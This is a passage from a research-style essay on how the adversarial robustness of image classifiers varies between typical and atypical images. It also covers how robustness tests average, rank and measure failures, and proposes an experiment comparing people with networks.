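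Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large regions cause adversarial examples, because a region that extends in almost every direction lies close to every image. In a simplified model, each dimension a region lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. This adds about 510 for a region with 10 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060, excluding a term that depends on the region's size. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had smaller participation ratios were more robust, and random noise was further from their categories. In the most robust networks, some of the smallest regions, with ratios of 80 to 140, yielded recognisable deer, dogs and horses instead of noise.

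The causal claim is less secure than the correlation. If a network is fragile, a tiny change can move random noise into a category, so the images the search collects are still nearly random and vary in almost every direction. The high ratio may therefore be a result of fragility rather than its cause. Photographs also cover only part of what human categories include, since people can recognise a cat in a sketch or a grainy print too.

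Random noise is about as outlying as an image can be, but in standard networks it lies very close to regions that the network confidently assigns to each category, so a small adversarial perturbation can change its label. An outlying image can therefore be close to a boundary, although a map with cars on the left and trucks on the right would suggest otherwise. ReLU networks have very stable labels far from the data, but this does not contradict the result for noise, because most inputs that far out are not valid images.

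### Pixel distance and perceptual distance

Robustness tests usually apply the same limit on pixel changes to every image, but people see noise more easily in smooth images than in cluttered ones, where detail masks it. If typical photographs are smoother than atypical ones, a pixel change of the same size is more visible in the typical ones.

The choice of unit can then make typicality appear to matter or hide its effect. The table shows made-up results for two networks, with changes measured in steps of colour value.

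| | Typical, smooth | Atypical, cluttered |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that people notice | 2 | 6 |
| Change that alters network A's label | 4 | 4 |
| The same, as a multiple of the smallest visible change | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Change that alters network B's label | 3 | 9 |
| The same, as a multiple of the smallest visible change | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Measured in pixels, network A is equally robust at both images. Relative to human vision, it is three times as robust at the typical image, and its answer for the atypical image changes before anyone could see a difference. Network B is three times as robust at the atypical image in pixels, but equally robust at both relative to human vision, because clutter in the atypical image means the change must be three times as large for people to notice it. If the typical photographs were the cluttered ones, adjusting for human vision would instead raise both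 networks' robustness at the atypical image relative to the typical one.

Dividing by the human threshold compares the perturbation needed to change a network's answer with the perturbation a person can notice, so it does not show whether people would also change their answer. It would still improve comparisons between images. None of the experiments described above on typicality and classifiers' labels expressed perturbations this way.

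Direction matters even among perturbations that people cannot see. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied models that use a network's features to predict activity in parts of the human brain, such as an area that responds to faces. They perturbed photographs by an amount that people in a pilot experiment could not detect. Perturbations aimed at a model could move its prediction for a face from one extreme to the other, while the same noise in shuffled order had little effect. The predictions of models built on adversarially trained networks changed much less. The study used the same perturbation limit, set by the pilot experiment, for all images and did not compare typical images with atypical ones.

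Image resolution also complicates the comparison. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, prepared the same photographs at several sizes and measured the smallest change at which 90% of attacks succeed. For a CLIP-based classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change fell from 1.74 millionths at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.173 millionths at 400 by 400. This means the typical change to one colour value fell from about 0.34 to 0.11 of a step on the 0–255 scale. But the larger image has 39 times as many values, so the total length of the perturbation roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29. As resolution increased, the classifier therefore became less robust when measured by the change per value, but more robust when measured by total length. The same problem would arise in comparing typical and atypical images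 from collections with different resolutions.

### Do bounds on robustness apply to people?

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a limit on robustness that holds for any way of sorting images into categories, including a person's. The limit applies to any category that contains at most half of all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour channels. For any positive c, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in such a category stay in it under every change to at most 2 + c√h·n colour values. With c = 2 and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, more than 99.9% of the images in the category can each be moved out of it by changing at most 778 of their 150,528 values.

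The proof treats each possible image as a point and links two points if the images differ in a single value. In this network, any set that is not too large grows enormously when one adds every point within about n links of it. If many images in a category were farther than that from any image outside it, adding every point within about n links of them would produce a set that lies inside the category but is larger than it, which is impossible.

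To apply the limit to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who sees images on a screen and gives each one a label or no label. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated image always gets the same one. Most possible images look like static, so the person would leave at least half of them unlabelled. The labelled images then form a category to which the limit applies, and a small change to nearly any of them can produce an unlabelled image. Conversely, a small change can give meaning to static. They illustrate this with the outline of a parachute, which alters few pixels but is easy to see over either static or a photograph.

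This argument has little bearing on how people see photographs, because the theorem gives every possible image equal weight. Each photograph has an astronomical number of noisy versions that people could still recognise, and the noisiest of these far outnumber the rest. Nearly all the labelled images are therefore barely recognisable and close to looking like static, or, in the terms used here, ambiguous between something and nothing. The theorem implies that these images are fragile, which is unsurprising, and it would still hold if no small change could alter how people label any clear photograph.

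The parachute also changes what the image shows, so a person who then answers "parachute" has not made a mistake.

Line drawings do not explain the limit for ordinary Euclidean distance either, as Dai and Gifford acknowledge. With 256 levels per colour value, that limit is about 7 for the same share of images. Changing 778 values from one extreme to the other moves an image a distance of √778 ≈ 28, so a drawing can be four times the limit. A distance of 7 spread over the whole image is a typical change of less than five steps per value. In the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people rarely misnamed photographs even when each value could change by up to 16 steps. This does not contradict the theorem, since photographs are a negligible share of the images it covers.

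The stored answers are another weak point, because a person may label a near-static image on one occasion and not on another. The computer keeps the first answer, so two almost identical images can fall on different sides of the boundary by chance. Dai and Gifford note that their results cover only such hard decisions, and that how they apply to graded judgments is still an open question.

Other theories try to avoid the problem of counting all images by allowing for where real images lie. One result that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine states that an image from a category is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a different answer, with a probability of at least

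1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density that the category reaches anywhere. The bound is informative only if U is not too large. They estimated the volume that real categories occupy and found that it shrinks roughly as e^(−λn), where n is now the number of colour values. For seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. If a category fits into so small a volume, its density must be enormous. At 96 by 96 pixels, the bound would become informative only for mean squared changes above about λ/π = 0.93, while two images of random noise differ by only 1/6 on average.

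They may have underestimated the volumes, because they generated about 100 altered copies of each original photograph to get enough data, but the margin is wide. High-dimensional geometry alone therefore does not show that every classifier must be fragile on real photographs, and people could still be robust where current networks are not.

### Differences in learning

People and networks also learn differently, and some of these differences could affect typical and atypical images unequally. The table lists the ones that these experiments bear on.

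| Difference | Tested in networks? |
|---|---|
| Which unusual examples the learner sees | Yes. Removing atypical images makes typical ones more robust after adversarial training. |
| Practice with adversarial perturbations | Yes. After it, atypical images remain less robust than typical ones. |
| One correct label per image | Partly, without separate results by typicality. |
| The option of giving no label | In theory only, by Dai and Gifford. |
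| Continuous visual experience | A limited search found no test that compares typical with atypical images. |

A classifier usually learns from images that each have one correct label. A person who sees a plate that looks like an apple can notice both the plate and the resemblance, but the training target is 100% plate. The loss keeps falling as the plate logit rises further above the apple logit, so training keeps pushing the network towards certainty. If the target were 70% plate and 30% apple, the loss would be lowest at a logit gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and training would push the network less to bend its decision boundary around this one picture.

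Lee and colleagues tested a version of this by softening the labels of training images in proportion to their difficulty, which improved adversarial robustness on several datasets. The softening could widen the difference in robustness between typical and atypical images, since a smaller logit gap at a difficult image may leave it closer to the boundary even as other images become more robust. CLIP's regions were still enormous, although it learned from captions instead of a fixed set of labels. This is weaker evidence because CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its training images and design.

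Continuous experience might matter most for unusual views. A child who watches a dog run across a park sees it close up, then small and partly hidden behind a bench, and can tell from the movement that it is the same dog. The child can use the familiar view to learn about the unfamiliar one without anyone naming either. Most classifiers learn from separate photographs, and although random crops imitate small camera movements, they do not show the dog from a new angle.

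An experiment could give two networks the same video frames and the same few labels. One would receive the frames in order and learn to keep its responses steady between consecutive frames, while the other would receive them shuffled. If continuity matters, the first network should have lower flip rates, particularly for outlying images that show a familiar object from an unusual angle. Continuity should help less with ambiguous images, such as the plate that looks like an apple, because a longer view from the same angle would not make the plate look less like an apple.

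## What typicality changes in robustness testing

A robustness test usually produces one number for all its images, such as an average flip rate. If the predicted label changes more often for atypical images than for typical ones, this number depends on the proportion of atypical images in the test set.

### How an average hides the difference

Suppose a test set has 800 typical images and 200 atypical ones, and some perturbation changes the classifier's label for 2% of the typical images and 30% of the atypical ones. That makes 16 + 60 = 76 changes in 1,000 images, a flip rate of 7.6%. If 60% of the images the classifier receives in use are atypical, its flip rate there is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%.

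The mix of typical and atypical images can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. A second classifier that flips on 7% of typical images and 12% of atypical ones has a flip rate of 8.0% on the test set, slightly worse than the first classifier's 7.6%. In use, the second classifier's rate is 10.0%, which is lower than the first's.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give a general version of this calculation. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate the misclassification rate λᵢ in each. If a share Opᵢ of the inputs in use falls in cell i, the overall rate is

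λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Test sets often don't match the proportions of typical and atypical images found in use, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of images for every category. Splitting the results into typical and atypical images is very coarse, but it lets a user recalculate the average robustness for a different mix. The recalculation fails if the atypical images in use are more unusual than those in the test set.

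Measured robustness depends strongly on which images a test includes. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) split 100 test images for each of two networks into an easier and a harder half by the network's loss. Loss is higher when the network gives the correct category a lower probability. The average distance to a label change was 2.2 times as large for the easier half in one network and 2.6 times in the other. Part of the difference comes from counting the distance as zero for misclassified images. Loss also comes from the tested network, so it measures confidence more directly than typicality.

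Giraudon and colleagues propose dividing each image's distance by a function of its loss. With two categories, this function is the logit gap. Since distance is roughly the gap divided by its gradient norm, their score is roughly an average of the inverse gradient norm. Under this score, the two halves differed only by factors of about 1.2 and 1.3. The score is useful for comparing classifiers tested on different images, but it removes the difference that matters to someone whose images are mostly difficult.

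*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) still averages a network's error over the whole test set and plots it against the amount of noise, without separating typical and atypical inputs. Separate curves would show whether the error rises at lower noise levels for one group. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) recommends examining robustness for each category and each image before using a model.

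### Worst cases and likely failures

Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. In a worst-case test, an image counts as a failure if any perturbation within the limit changes its label. No classifier that uses more than one label could pass this test at every possible input, because some inputs lie next to a decision boundary. In practice, testers run a worst-case search on each test image and average the results, so the score still depends on the mix of images.

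Probabilistic robustness measures how often failures occur. Under the definition in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), a network is robust if, with probability at least 1 − ε, its outputs for two nearby inputs drawn from the distribution in use differ by no more than k times the distance between the inputs. For labels, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes local robustness, the probability that a random perturbation leaves one image's label unchanged, from total robustness, the average of this probability over the images likely to occur in use. If 1% of perturbations change an image's label, the image fails the worst-case test but has a local robustness of 99%.

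The worst case matters most when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can search for the 1% of perturbations that work. If the attacker can also choose the photograph, the flip rate of the most fragile group matters more than the average, however rare that group is.

When there is no attacker, a perturbation that almost never occurs does little harm. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers waste effort looking for failures that users will hardly ever encounter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues similarly that training a network to withstand every perturbation is too conservative, and that training it to withstand most of them lowers accuracy less.

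A model that will be tested for probabilistic robustness need not be trained with a method designed for it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness did, but it also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images more.

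Weighting failures by likelihood can hide a high failure rate on atypical images. If these images make up 1% of inputs and small perturbations change the model's prediction 30% of the time, they add only 0.3 percentage points to the average failure rate. This is reasonable if every failure is equally harmful. But when a car's camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, that one failure may do as much harm as a thousand common ones, so testers should report the failure rate for unusual pedestrians separately.

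Robustness tests also have to check whether the label is correct, because a classifier that always answers "dog" never changes its label, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their work on reliability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) therefore counts a failure whenever a wrong category's logit equals or exceeds the correct one's.

### One perturbation size for every image

Most tests allow the same maximum change to every image, but a smaller change may be enough to alter an ambiguous image's true category. A modest change could turn a picture that is only just a truck into a car, and a classifier that still answered "truck" would be wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls such cases invariance adversarial examples. Any classifier that keeps its answer under changes larger than an image's distance to the true category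 boundary will have them.

It is unclear how often a perturbation within the usual limits changes what people see in an image. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that images from different categories in common datasets are much further apart than those limits. However, these distances are between images in the datasets, which may contain few borderline cases. A small change to an ambiguous image could alter what people see without turning it into another image in the datasets.

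Some training methods give each image its own perturbation limit. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) raises the limit for images where the network can stay robust. The average limit reached about 11 steps per colour value, above the usual 8, though some images stayed below 8. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also bases each limit on how vulnerable the image is, which improved robustness on several datasets.

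A test should not set its limits this way, because the most fragile images would get the easiest test. The limits should be based on human judgments instead. For example, the limit could be the largest change at which 90% of people still give the original category.

An outlying image may have no agreed label. When a cell contains no data, Zhao and colleagues treat the classifier's most common prediction there as correct. This assumes that the classifier does better than guessing in regions with no data. It is safer to ask people for the label and, if they disagree, to report the flip rate as a measure of consistency rather than error.

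Testing many perturbation sizes also avoids relying on a single limit. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes plotting accuracy against perturbation size for both people and models, including changes that people can see. Separate curves for typical and atypical images would show whether accuracy differs between them at small sizes or only at large ones.

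### Choosing test images by ambiguity and atypicality

Labelling test images by hand is expensive, so testers want to start with the images the network is most likely to misclassify. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a ranking method, DuFP, that uses the tested network's features just before the logits. It uses the distances between a test input and nearby training examples to estimate how dense each category is around that input.

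The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest competing category divided by that of the predicted one. The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted category. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to between 0 and 1, and usually weights ambiguity at 80% and atypicality at 20%.

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. They compared it with 23 baselines, including confidence scores, measures of which units an input activates, and methods that compare the input with training examples. They scored each ranking by how early the misclassified inputs appeared. Random order scores about 50%, while a perfect ranking scores 100% minus half the error rate, or about 90% on clean CIFAR-10.

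The table compares DuFP with ranking by the gap between the top two probabilities, a simple measure of ambiguity.

| Dataset | Clean, DuFP | Clean, probability gap | Adversarial, DuFP | Adversarial, probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.5% | 83.9% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 77.2% | 55.6% | 49.8% |
| Street numbers | 90.9% | 88.8% | 65.8% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.5% |
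| News articles | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 95.6% | 90.8% | 84.7% | 82.7% |

DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 tests and second in the other four. On adversarial street numbers, a method based on which units the inputs activated scored 69.4%, although that kind of method did badly in most other tests. DuFP was slow on large datasets. It took 19 minutes to rank the encyclopaedia entries, while ranking them by the probability gap took less than a second.

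Combining the atypicality and ambiguity scores generally predicted errors better than using either alone, though ambiguity contributed more. Atypicality therefore helps predict errors that ambiguity misses. But predicting errors is different from predicting label changes, because an outlying image can keep the same wrong label under every small perturbation. The atypicality score also depends on the tested network's features, so an ordinary image will count as atypical if the network represents it unusually.

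The error rate in a ranked test is not a reliable estimate of the overall failure rate. If testers check only the 1,000 top-ranked images and find 400 errors, they have found errors efficiently, but the error rate in use could be far below 40%. To estimate that rate, testers need a random sample, or weights that correct for how they chose the images.

### When unstable labels reveal errors

If wrong predictions were less stable than correct ones, testers could find errors without labelling any data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes: a 2° rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to how often the predicted label stays the same and how little the confidence changes.

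The experiments used CIFAR-10, two other sets of natural images and OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. They compared the scores by how often a randomly chosen correct prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and adapted to these datasets, the figure was 87.6% for ordinary confidence and 81.9% for consistency. Confidence also did better on average in transformers and in networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. Consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

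The logit gap explains most of this result. For a label to change, the fall in the leading logit plus the rise in a competitor must at least equal the gap between them. If the logit vector moves a distance D, this sum can't exceed √2 D. An image with a gap of 3 therefore keeps its label as long as its logits move less than about 2.1.

Stability can add information only if the logits move differently for correct and wrong predictions with the same gap. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by gap and compared the movements within each group. The size of the movement identified errors 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

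Consistency did help when changes to the input had distorted the network's confidence. On images with added noise, it beat the logit gap by 5 to 11 percentage points. For adversarial perturbations of up to 2 steps, it distinguished clean images from adversarial ones 83% of the time. Confidence did so 37% of the time, because the attack makes the network very confident in a wrong answer. PRO relies on a similar idea to detect unfamiliar images.

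Combining consistency with confidence helped under noise only when the researchers had labelled examples of similar noise. An attacker who also aimed for stable labels could make adversarial images look more consistent than clean ones, but only 6% of these attacks changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

Some networks were also stable but often wrong. The adapted convolutional networks classified only 62% to 65% of the retinal scans correctly, yet they kept the same label under more than 91% of the perturbations. One cause was that some conditions were rare in the training data but not in the test data.

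Kalita and Singh reproduced this effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from training. Accuracy on birds and cats fell from 77% to 9%, but the share of changes that left their labels unchanged fell only from 87% to 82%. The experiment varied how common whole categories were, so it does not compare unusual birds with ordinary ones.

The logit gap also provides a guarantee that takes little computation. Kalita and Singh measured how far the logits moved for a separate set of images and certified a test image if its gap was too large to be closed by the movements seen in 95% of that set. In this setting, at most 5% of all images should be certified and still change label, and the observed share was 0.02%. But the guarantee covers all images together, so if 5% of images were atypical, every one of them could be certified and then change label without violating it.

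### A fair experiment with people and networks

A direct comparison needs photographs that are new to the tested networks and a measure of typicality that does not depend on those networks. A group of people could name what each photograph shows and rate how good an example of its category it is. A photograph would be ambiguous if people split between two categories, and outlying if nearly everyone gave it the same name but rated it as unusual. Because people and networks have seen different things, a separate network could measure how closely each photograph resembles the tested networks' training images.

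The typical and atypical photographs should have similar contrast and texture, so that perturbations of the same pixel size are about equally visible. Researchers should estimate visibility from patches with similar texture but no recognisable object. Adjusting the perturbation for each photograph until people just notice it would not work, because people would then detect changes equally well in every photograph by design.

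Pixel distance alone does not predict how often a perturbation changes an image's label. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images about half as far as brightening did, but it changed 21.7% of labels, compared with 2.8% for brightening. The experiment should therefore compare typical and atypical photographs separately for each type of change. People and networks should be given the same perturbed pictures, including adversarial ones made with networks that are not being tested.

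People and networks would both do two tasks. In the detection task, they would be given three pictures, two identical and one perturbed, and pick the odd one out. A network without internal noise could detect any difference, so the experimenter would add equal noise to its responses until its accuracy matched people's average on a separate set of ordinary photographs. Testing several layers would show whether the result depends on where the noise is added.

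In the naming task, people and networks would choose from the same list of categories before and after each perturbation. People sometimes change their answer even when the photograph is the same, so some trials should repeat the unperturbed photograph. The rate of changed answers on those trials shows how often people would change their answer without a perturbation.

The table shows how to read the results for a network, with outlying and ambiguous photographs analysed separately.

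| Detection in atypical photographs, compared with typical ones | Label changes | Answer supported |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Fewer | Changes register less and labels are steadier |
| Better | More | Changes register more and labels are more fragile |
| Worse | More | Changes register less, but labels are more fragile |
| Better | Fewer | Changes register more, but labels are steadier |

The network resembles people only if its differences go in the same direction as theirs in both tasks. If outlying and ambiguous photographs fall into different rows, no single relation between typicality and robustness describes the network.

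The experimenter should also compare label changes among photographs with similar logit gaps, to separate the effect of typicality from that of confidence. This will probably work better for outlying photographs than for ambiguous ones, which may rarely have gaps as large as those of typical photographs. In tests on people, the experimenter could compare photographs with equal confidence ratings.

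The experiment would also need about 430 photographs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 5% and 10% at the 5% significance level. A random test set in which 2% of images are atypical would have to contain more than 21,000 images to supply that many atypical ones, so the experimenter should search for atypical photographs instead.
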